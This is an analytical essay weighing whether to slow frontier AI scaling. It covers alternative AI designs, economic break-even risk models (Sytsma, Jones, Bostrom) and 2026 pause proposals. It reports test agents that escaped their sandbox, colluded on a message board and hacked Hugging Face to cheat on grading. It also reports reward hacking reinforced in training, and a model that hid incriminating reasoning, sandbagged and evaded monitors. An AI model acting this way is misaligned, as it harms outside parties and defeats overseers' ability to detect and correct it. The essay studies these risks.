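Some of the best evidence that developing frontier language models is dangerous comes from the companies doing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online, shared discoveries on an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading public model.

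The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they expected the grading program to also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. In their written reasoning, some agents acknowledged that they were probably exceeding their authority. One paused because its task did not cover harm to a real company, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

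OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The agents could behave this way without any desire for power, because training had rewarded the model for completing tasks. During one of the model's training runs, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computers became more common and were themselves rewarded. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend) as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

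The incident was not a near-catastrophe. The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Outsiders would find that belief hard to check. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The behaviour began developing in May, so the account of its origins comes mostly from OpenAI.

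Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. In October, India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, announced that several AI developers had reported models that exceeded their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. None of those organisations had noticed, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, though an official said the damage was fairly limited. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the AI security company Manifold Security counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The count shows that the problem is not confined to one laboratory, but it cannot be used to identify which kinds of model are most likely to cause it, because only 12 percent of the disclosures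 gave the exact model and version and there is no total number of agents for comparison.

### A more dangerous model that behaves better

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI guards against both malicious users directing such a model and the model taking unauthorised actions itself. Unauthorised actions could happen inside the company before anyone outside has access.

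In OpenAI's tests, Astra was more capable than its predecessor but also better behaved. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July test and surrounded them with tempting targets that the models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

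If these results hold up, scaling does not inevitably make models less obedient, and some of the risk depends on how carefully developers train them. But OpenAI designed the tests itself, after learning from the July incident what to look for, and models may behave differently in situations it did not foresee. More capable models can also do more damage when they fail. Halving the number of serious failures reduces expected harm only if the average failure does less than twice as much damage as before.

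### What language models learn from people

The main argument for staying with language models is that they learn from human text. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that during pre-training, whatever people usually write in a situation becomes what the model does in that situation. People who write something kind are not usually planning to betray the reader, so kind behaviour in a model trained on their writing is not usually a trick either.

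Byrnes points out that brains do not learn in this way. Someone who watches a stranger queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless he already wants some. People also have social instincts that make them want to fit in. A machine that learned the way a brain does, but lacked those instincts, could understand people very well without caring about them.

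He estimates that imitation accounts for 99 percent of what a current language model can do. In his example, which uses partly invented numbers, a model's chance of producing a correct proof of a hard theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after pre-training and 30 percent after reinforcement learning. Pre-training then provides 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly selects among kinds of behaviour the model has already learned from people.

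Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to overtake language models, one more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games through reinforcement learning. Its goals would come from a reward function, which is code that scores what the system does, and nobody knows how to write one that would make a powerful system care about people. By default, he expects such a system to treat people as objects to manipulate and to act friendly only while that serves its goals. It would also keep learning while it worked, so it might behave quite differently a few months after passing a safety test.

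If Byrnes is right, moving from language models to another general learner could increase the risk of losing control. Silver's plan to learn without human examples is the closest of the designs described earlier to what Byrnes fears. LeCun's system would also act and learn from the results, so it could have some of the same problems. Scientist AI would avoid these problems if it worked as its designers hope, because it would only make predictions.

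In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a more powerful kind of AI that could replace language models. If he is right, a cap on training compute would hardly affect it, and tens of thousands of groups or people could build it. He also complains that researchers pursuing such a replacement can present themselves as allies of the campaigns against language models. A policy that redirects research away from language models could therefore fund more dangerous work unless policymakers chose the projects carefully.

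These arguments concern AI that nobody has built and that Byrnes thinks is probably 5 to 25 years away. In a reply below his essay, a commenter who appears to be the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that such systems could differ from language models in how hard they are to align. But he argues that several existing methods would still work, including training on human feedback, inspecting a network's internal activity and restricting what a system can do. Developers might also use a language model as one component of such a system. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Some safety research would then carry over, but the problem of writing the reward function would remain.

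Byrnes does not want developers to build AGI from language models either. He doubts that it would work. If it did, he thinks developers would probably have relied much more on reinforcement learning and much less on human text, which would remove the reason today's models behave decently. OpenAI's finding that cheating grew more common during reinforcement learning fits this concern. Byrnes has not changed his view of the next generation as agents have improved. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* covers why he expects ruthless superintelligence. The interviewer, however, had approached him after noticing that Claude Code remained friendly as it became more capable.

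His argument implies that a cap on total training compute could make a model of a given ability less trustworthy. Under such a cap, developers can choose how to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning gives them more ability per operation, they will probably shift compute towards it, and less of the models' behaviour will come from human text. Regulators could respond with a separate limit on reinforcement learning, though they would first need evidence that this shift was happening and was harmful.

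### Readable reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and this can help people supervise them. A second program can read the text and raise an alarm when the model considers cheating or breaking out of its environment. The text can be useful even if it describes what happens inside the network imperfectly, because an agent that has to plan a long attack in words will often reveal the plan.

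After the July incident, OpenAI used its agents' chains of thought to reconstruct what they had done and why. But the investigation began with an alarm about unusual activity with login credentials, more than a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Readable reasoning protects people only if a person or program checks it in time. OpenAI has since added monitoring that is supposed to stop suspicious activity automatically.

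This protection is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on an evaluation, it did so without being caught. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out certain acts of sabotage that the testers had requested.

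This evidence compares only two models from one developer, and most of it comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign that Astra hid secret messages in ordinary-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning. Even so, the evidence weakens the case for language models, because their reasoning became harder to monitor as they became more dangerous. It also makes some of the reassuring results harder to interpret. If the monitors in the programming simulation relied on chains of thought, Astra might have received fewer flags partly because it left less evidence. The test with tempting targets provides stronger evidence because it looked at what the model attempted to do.

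The alternatives differ in how much of their knowledge and reasoning people could read. Scientist AI is designed to give intermediate statements and their probabilities, which people could check, and neurosymbolic systems store some of their knowledge as explicit rules. JEPA predicts abstract descriptions that need not correspond to any words. There would also be no reason to expect a system that learned without human examples to think in a human language. A language model whose reasoning is only partly visible could still be easier to supervise than a general learner whose reasoning was never readable.

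### Narrow models in the wrong hands

A protein model has almost no chance of escaping human control, because it takes no actions and represents only molecules. People could still misuse it, because the same calculation that finds a molecule to block a viral protein could find one that blocks a protein the human body needs. A poisoner would have to make and deliver the substance, but the model could save them some of the research.

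Narrow models also lack chatbots' ability to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. A protein model receives a list of amino acids and returns a shape, so there is no conversation that could indicate the user's purpose. Its developers have to control access to it or leave dangerous material out of its training data.

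Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* says that AlphaFold will not cause an existential catastrophe "on its own", but concedes that useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate in medical research. Both statements can be true, because a person could misuse a model to cause a catastrophe that the model would not cause alone.

One of the essay's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells. A person or a conventional program would have to approve each experiment, and the assistant would be unable to persuade people or copy itself to other computers. These limits would do a lot to keep the assistant under control, but they would prevent misuse only if whoever approved the experiments was honest and understood them.

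Better narrow models could increase the risk of biological misuse even if language models stopped improving, because existing language models can already explain specialised software to people who lack the training to use it. Continued scaling might well increase the risk more, since a stronger general model could also give more help with the work beyond using the software.

### A predictor and the agent someone could build around it

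Bengio argues for Scientist AI on the grounds that ordinary goals could give a system reasons to deceive people and seek power. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better if nobody switches it off, if it has more resources, and if people who might object do not know its plans. A system that only estimated probabilities would have no such reasons, as long as its training never rewarded it for the effects of its answers. This would hold even if it understood deception thoroughly.

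The main objection is that users could turn the predictor into an agent, as they can with a route planner, by adding a short program that queries it for the action that would best achieve their goal and then carries out that action. Mateusz points out that the risk depends on the abilities of the whole system. If a user wanted to increase a company's profits, and the predictor correctly estimated that deceiving customers was the most effective way, the program would deceive them even though the predictor has no goals.

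Bengio's design would still have an advantage over an agent with hidden goals. The user's goal would be written down where others could see it, and the predictor could estimate how much harm a plan was likely to cause. Ordinary code would block answers that raised the risk too much. But anyone with the predictor's weights could run it without that code, so its developers would have to keep the weights secret.

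The code would also need to consider whole projects. In the earlier illustration, it allowed an answer if the answer raised the logarithm of the odds of harm by no more than 0.5. Ten answers at that limit could together raise the odds from 0.001 to

0.001 × e^(10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15

which is a probability of about 13 percent, up from 0.1. To prevent this, the designers could have the predictor estimate the combined effect of a series of answers, though users might divide a project among several accounts.

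Removing the predictor's goals addresses only the dangers that come from the predictor itself. A criminal would still benefit from its knowledge, and a careless company could use it to build an agent that nobody could easily stop. Firms would have commercial reasons to build agents, as Google did when it let its cooling system act directly. The argument for removing goals is convincing if access to the predictor is securely controlled, but much weaker if anyone can download it.

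### What a freeze leaves in place

If developers stopped training stronger models today, Astra would still exist. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of its July agents. A freeze on training compute might delay this, but existing abilities would keep spreading through distillation and better algorithms.

A freeze on scaling would not take away the AI agents and hacking tools that criminals already use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident* reports that an outsider used agentic techniques to break into the internal systems of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, and obtained customers' names and email addresses. According to The Indian Express, CERT-In has also found a criminal campaign in which publicly available AI hacking tools greatly shortened the time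 between a break-in and the damage.

Slowing the scaling of frontier models could make defence easier. While models keep improving, each new one may find software flaws that the last one missed, and defenders have to start again. If the models stopped improving, defenders could use them to find and repair a large share of the flaws that attackers could find with the same models. The advantage would be smaller in biology, because weaknesses in the human body can't be patched like software.

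A freeze would do the least to reduce harms from wide deployment. Premise 1 relies on many more people and firms using existing models, which would also increase impersonation, manipulation and pressure on jobs. *Keep The Future Human* predicts "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even if nobody builds AGI. Faster diffusion would reduce the economic cost of a slowdown, but it would give society less time to adjust to existing models.

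### Which risks fall, stay or rise

The table compares each alternative with continued scaling of language models. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Alternative | Misuse | Loss of control | Harm from wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing language models, with no stronger ones | Stays, but stops growing as fast | Falls, though agents can still exceed their tasks | Stays, and may rise if adoption speeds up |
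| Small specialised language models | Stays, because they are easy to copy | Falls | Stays |
| Narrow scientific models | Falls in most fields, but could rise in biology | Falls sharply | Falls |
| Scientist AI | Stays, and could rise if the weights leaked | Falls, if the theory holds and nobody builds an agent around it | Stays |
| World models and learners without human examples | Unknown, but probably similar at equal ability | Might rise | Probably similar at equal ability |

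Premise 3 is strongest for narrow systems, but these are also the least able to replace what further scaling would bring. It is weakest for the general learners that might replace language models completely. For existing models, it holds only compared with stronger models, because a freeze would keep the danger near its 2026 level rather than remove it.

No study seems to have measured catastrophic risk for each kind of AI, so nobody can responsibly put probabilities in the table. Current tests would not provide them either. OpenAI's tests with tempting targets, for example, show whether an agent attempts something forbidden. A protein model or a predictor doesn't attempt anything, so it would get a perfect score no matter what people did with its answers. A fair comparison would have to give each kind of AI the same users, including malicious ones, and give those users the same freedom to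 connect it to other software, then record the harm that the users, AI and software could do together.

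## How much risk would justify the lost output

Even if the alternatives to scaling lower catastrophic risk, premise 4 holds only if the reduction is worth the lost output. Economists compare the two using a break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected loss equals the output gained by going faster. Anyone who thinks the extra risk is higher than this should prefer to slow down. Published estimates range from about 1 percent to 97 percent, mostly because people count different things as losses and gains.

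### What RAND's figures imply

In his study for RAND, Sytsma calculated how much better the tool economy would have to be to make up for its missing growth, but he did not model catastrophe. He used certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the smallest guaranteed payment a person would accept in place of it. For a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, that might be $40, or $25 for a more cautious person. An economy with agents is a gamble of this kind because its growth varies so much between simulations.

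Sytsma added up each economy's output until 2045, discounting it by 8 percent a year, and found the boost that would make a planner indifferent between the two economies.

| Planner's risk aversion | Boost the tool economy needs | Value as a multiple of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | 23% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 10 (high) | 10% | 1.2 |

Cautious planners need a smaller boost because they give little weight to the few simulations with explosive growth. The discount rate keeps the boost modest for all planners, because agents build up most of their lead late in the period. At 8 percent, a dollar of output in 2045 counts for 21 cents today.

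A rough calculation, which is not Sytsma's, converts the boost into a break-even risk. Suppose that agents bring a probability p of a catastrophe that destroys all output from the start. At low risk aversion, the agents' economy is worth 1.23 times the tool economy, so the two are equal when

(1 − p) × 1.23 = 1

p = 1 − 1/1.23 ≈ 19%

This treats losing everything as an ordinary gamble, which even Sytsma's least risk-averse planner would not do. That planner's utility function gives a break-even risk of about 10 percent. A planner with a risk aversion of 1 or more would accept no risk of zero output, because utility falls without limit as output approaches zero.

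The 19 percent also ignores everything after 2045. Sytsma estimates that if the difference in growth continued, the tool economy would need benefits worth 2.4 to 7.7 times 2025 GDP. At his discount rate, all the future output of an economy growing at 2 percent is worth about 18 times its present output, so 7.7 times GDP is a boost of 43 percent and gives a break-even risk of 30 percent. Counting the later years raises the acceptable risk because the gain from agents grows faster than the output at stake.

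Sytsma also estimated the cost of a shorter delay. In the median simulation, getting agents that can help to multiply themselves one year earlier is worth 60 percent of 2025 GDP, with a range from 20 percent at the 5th percentile to 380 percent at the 95th. His method moves the whole path of output forward, so roughly 20 of the 60 percentage points come from growth that would happen without agents. Since all output until 2045 in the agents' economy is worth about 15 times 2025 GDP, a year's delay justifies the lost output if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 or 4 percentage points.

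He concludes that the losses from a delay of about 24 months or more would exceed the safety benefits that justify keeping to tools. But two years without agents cannot lose as much output as twenty. He gets this result by dividing a figure for the most cautious planner by a median that doesn't account for caution.

### Jones's gamble with growth and extinction

None of these figures includes the value of the lives that a catastrophe would end. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts life and consumption into one calculation. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but also carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The utility a person gets from consuming an amount c is

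u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

or ū + log c when γ equals 1. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. With γ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. With γ at 2 or more, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. If running the AI for another year carries a 1 percent risk of extinction and raises consumption by 10 percent, the expected loss of life is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times as much.

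With γ at 1, it is best to stop after 40 years. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the value of life rises much faster, so it is best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost of the first year is already 12 percent of consumption, and people should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration. Nobody knows the real yearly risk, and doubling it can change the best policy from 40 years of AI to none.

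His value of life also lowers the break-even risk estimated from Sytsma's table. If losing a year of life is as bad as losing six years of consumption, and all output counts as consumption, that risk drops from 19 percent to about 4 percent (0.23 / 6.23).

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of adopting the AI. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. Jones calculated the rows for 10 percent growth and for unlimited consumption. The other two rows apply his formula to the growth that economists in the Chicago Fed survey expect under rapid AI progress, and to Sytsma's median for agents, as if each lasted forever.

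| What the AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 3.5% a year | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Growth of 4.6% a year | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 5% | 2% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7% | 3% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |

With γ at 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the literature uses higher values of γ. With γ at 2 or 3 and the more modest growth forecasts, an extra risk of 1 to 3 percent is enough to outweigh the benefits of faster growth.

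### Why longer lives matter more than growth

The last row of the table shows what happens if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. A tenth holiday in a year adds little to a rich person's life, but another healthy year is worth at least as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units", because both change the chance of being alive.

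Nearly all of the 29 percent in the middle column comes from longer lives. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so a life with a 1 percent yearly chance of death is worth 1 / 0.02, or 50 years. Halving the chance of death raises this to 1 / 0.015, or 67 years. People could accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for that improvement alone. If growth were 3.5 percent instead of 10, the 29 percent figure would fall only to 27 percent.

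The medical argument for scaling is therefore much stronger than the GDP argument, but it should count only the lives that a slower or narrower path could not save. If existing models and specialised medical AI achieved half the reduction in deaths, the remaining half would justify a risk of about 14 percent. Jones also assumes that the death rate falls as soon as people adopt the AI, but new drugs take years to test.

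Jones's model doesn't include the option of pausing while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden's extension of it, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds that option. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had produced wrong results for the best length of pause, and that pausing is the better choice in some cases under the corrected version.

### Adopting AI slowly while learning about its dangers

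A society that does not know how dangerous AI is could also adopt it cautiously and learn from experience. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, with damage proportional to its power, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and add others as confidence grows.

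In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Twenty years without one would reduce the probability that the technology is disastrous to about 8 percent, and forty years would reduce it to about 3 percent. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

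A more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a delay of a few years loses little of its total value when most of that value lies far in the future. If the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, a more powerful technology should instead spread faster.

Adoption in the example is slow partly because the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one. Workers with AI in Merali's second experiment earned 81 percent more per minute. If the new technology started with an advantage of about that size, then under the formula, at the lower growth rate, a fifth of sectors would adopt it at once and all of them within about 25 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. But many faults appear only in use, so slow adoption would delay the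 learning that is supposed to justify it. They acknowledge that learning from use could favour early experiments in a few sectors.

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument concerns the use of AI, and it is in tension with premise 1, which relies on firms adopting existing models quickly. They would support quick adoption only for uses that do limited damage and that firms could give up if necessary. They expect firms left alone to adopt too fast, because firms bear only part of the damage, and they suggest taxes or temporary bans in the most dangerous sectors. Such rules also have drawbacks. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on implants fell by 35 percent when it appeared that the law might be changed to extend product liability.

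### Bostrom and the deaths that continue during a delay

The strongest argument against waiting is that people are dying in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient could die before then. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure ageing as well as disease. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

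In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability p of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

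Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Suppose it starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its level each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But people in his model have 40 years left on average, so 2.5 percent of them die during that year. Each of them would have had an 80 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch, so these deaths reduce the average chance of survival by 2 points. The gains and losses are almost equal, and the best delay is about eight months.

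He does favour a pause between building the system and deploying it. He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they can test the finished system under controlled conditions, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI sooner than expected and then wait months or a few years before deploying it. He would launch quickly if the system repeatedly passed its tests and wait longer if it failed. A cap on training compute in 2026 would instead use up years of delay before researchers had the system they most needed to study.

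### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year, or less than 0.8 percent of humanity. The model uses 2.5 percent because it spreads deaths evenly over time, as if a child were as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. With the real death rate, the first year of waiting in the example loses about 0.6 points and still gains 2, and the best delay is roughly eight years instead of eight months.

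The same figures can be applied to a moderate slowdown. By the earlier estimate, a two-year freeze on training compute would leave developers about 14 months behind. About 72 million people die in 14 months, or 0.9 percent of humanity. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the freeze would save more lives in expectation than the delay would lose if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points.

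Superintelligence may not be the only way to extend life. Bostrom recognises that a breakthrough against ageing would make waiting much less harmful. He calculates that if age-related decline were about to slow by 90 percent, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a 10-year delay does now. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although that likelihood could change his conclusion. If premise 2 held for medicine, far fewer people would die because of a long delay.

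Bostrom's case for reaching AGI quickly also assumes that the danger arrives mainly at launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released the model responsible. A laboratory that hurried to build AGI and then kept it in-house for study could face a similar failure with a far more capable system. Bostrom considers a rise in deaths when AGI becomes possible and treats it as a reason to shorten the pause that follows, but it is also a reason to take longer to reach AGI.

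An average over everyone alive hides their conflicting interests. Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A sick 80-year-old might reasonably accept a gamble that would be terrible for a healthy child, who has most of a lifetime to lose. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances because he fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Many people would also object that developers who cause a catastrophe are responsible for the deaths in a way that people who delay a cure are not.

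### Which assumptions decide the answer

Much of the disagreement is about how large the risk is. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent. That is more than Jones would accept for growth alone with γ at 2, and much less than he would accept if AI also halved the death rate. But only the part of the risk that a slowdown removes should count in its favour.

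How much a year's delay would reduce the risk matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. If the risk is 10 percent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, a one-year delay removes 1 percentage point. That is more than the 0.8 percent of people who die in a year, but too little to justify the lost output if lives are given no value. If the risk falls by only a hundredth of its level each year, the delay removes 0.1 points, which is below both thresholds. A slowdown in which safety research stagnated would be hard to defend on any of these calculations.

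Discounting the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a hundredth each year justifies an immediate launch if future years count fully. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the best delay is 29 years, because centuries of extra life lose most of their value. Jones finds the opposite effect when AI brings wealth but does not lengthen lives. For unlimited consumption with γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction would then destroy more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

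The acceptable risk depends most on whether future people count. If they do, extinction is far worse than the deaths that occur during a year of waiting, because humanity recovers from those deaths, while extinction also prevents every later life. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as each year reduces AI risk by more than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Even so, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

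The final table shows the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. The first figure in each cell is Bostrom's. It counts only the lifespans of people alive now, without discounting, and is probably too short because his model uses a high death rate. The second figure comes from a separate calculation that counts only humanity's survival and assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The longest delays are unrealistic, since safety research is unlikely to keep reducing the risk at a steady rate for decades.

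| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its level | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None / none | None / 79 years | None / 170 years |
| 10% | None / 16 years | 8 months / 29 years | 9 years / 38 years |
| 50% | 7 months / 5 years | 2.6 years / 7 years | 3.9 years / 8 years |

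## Whether a slowdown could be agreed and kept

Every delay in the last table depends on people keeping to the slowdown, which is premise 5. They would be under pressure to break it, because customers may want the systems it forbids and rival companies and countries may overtake anyone who holds back.

### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Karnofsky expected AI to work as a tool by default. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern expects competition to turn tools into agents, because agents earn more money and become more intelligent.

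Firms earn more from agents because agents don't have to wait for people. Suppose a system takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another ten to check it. Making the system ten times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, and no further speedup can bring it below 10. Without the person's check, the faster system takes one minute. The faster the system gets, the larger the share of the total time a firm saves by removing the person.

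People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams, and at first the people contributed a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

Agents become more intelligent because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from. A tool that ranks drugs trains on whatever test results a laboratory gives it. An agent could request the ten tests it would learn most from, and might learn as much from far fewer experiments. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance. An agent that gives only advice could still start acting, so it lacks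 the guarantee that made people want a tool.

Drexler never denied that agents could be useful or that someone would build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a post in which he felt he had to say that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". His services model still suggests a partial reply to Gwern, which is that a firm can get much of the efficiency of an agent from a service with a narrow task. For example, a drug model can choose its next ten tests within a fixed budget and stop when it has ranked the molecules. This reply doesn't cover the time people spend approving decisions. On that point, Drexler's concession that someone would probably build agents unless actively prevented comes close to Gwern's conclusion.

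AI products have mostly developed as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, written to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that labs make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Chatbots became coding agents that can work for days, and Google let its cooling AI control the equipment directly. In Merali's second experiment, people made strong models' drafts worse, much as the chess players did.

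The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Byrnes estimates that language models get almost all their abilities from imitating text, which involves very little agency. Most agents on sale in 2026 also do limited jobs for a customer, as Drexler's services would. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company even though they had been given a limited job.

A rule that allows only tools would therefore constantly work against firms' interests, and the pressure to break it would grow as models improved. A cap on training compute avoids this problem because firms could keep using existing models as agents. Premise 5 is easier to defend for a delay than for a lasting switch to tools.

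### The calls and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask for a slowdown yet.

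*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he now thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

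Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

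Anthropic committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to give evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express, 2026).

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company described the pause as damaging to its competitive position.

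On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on how fast the frontier advances. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the speed limit would start as a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

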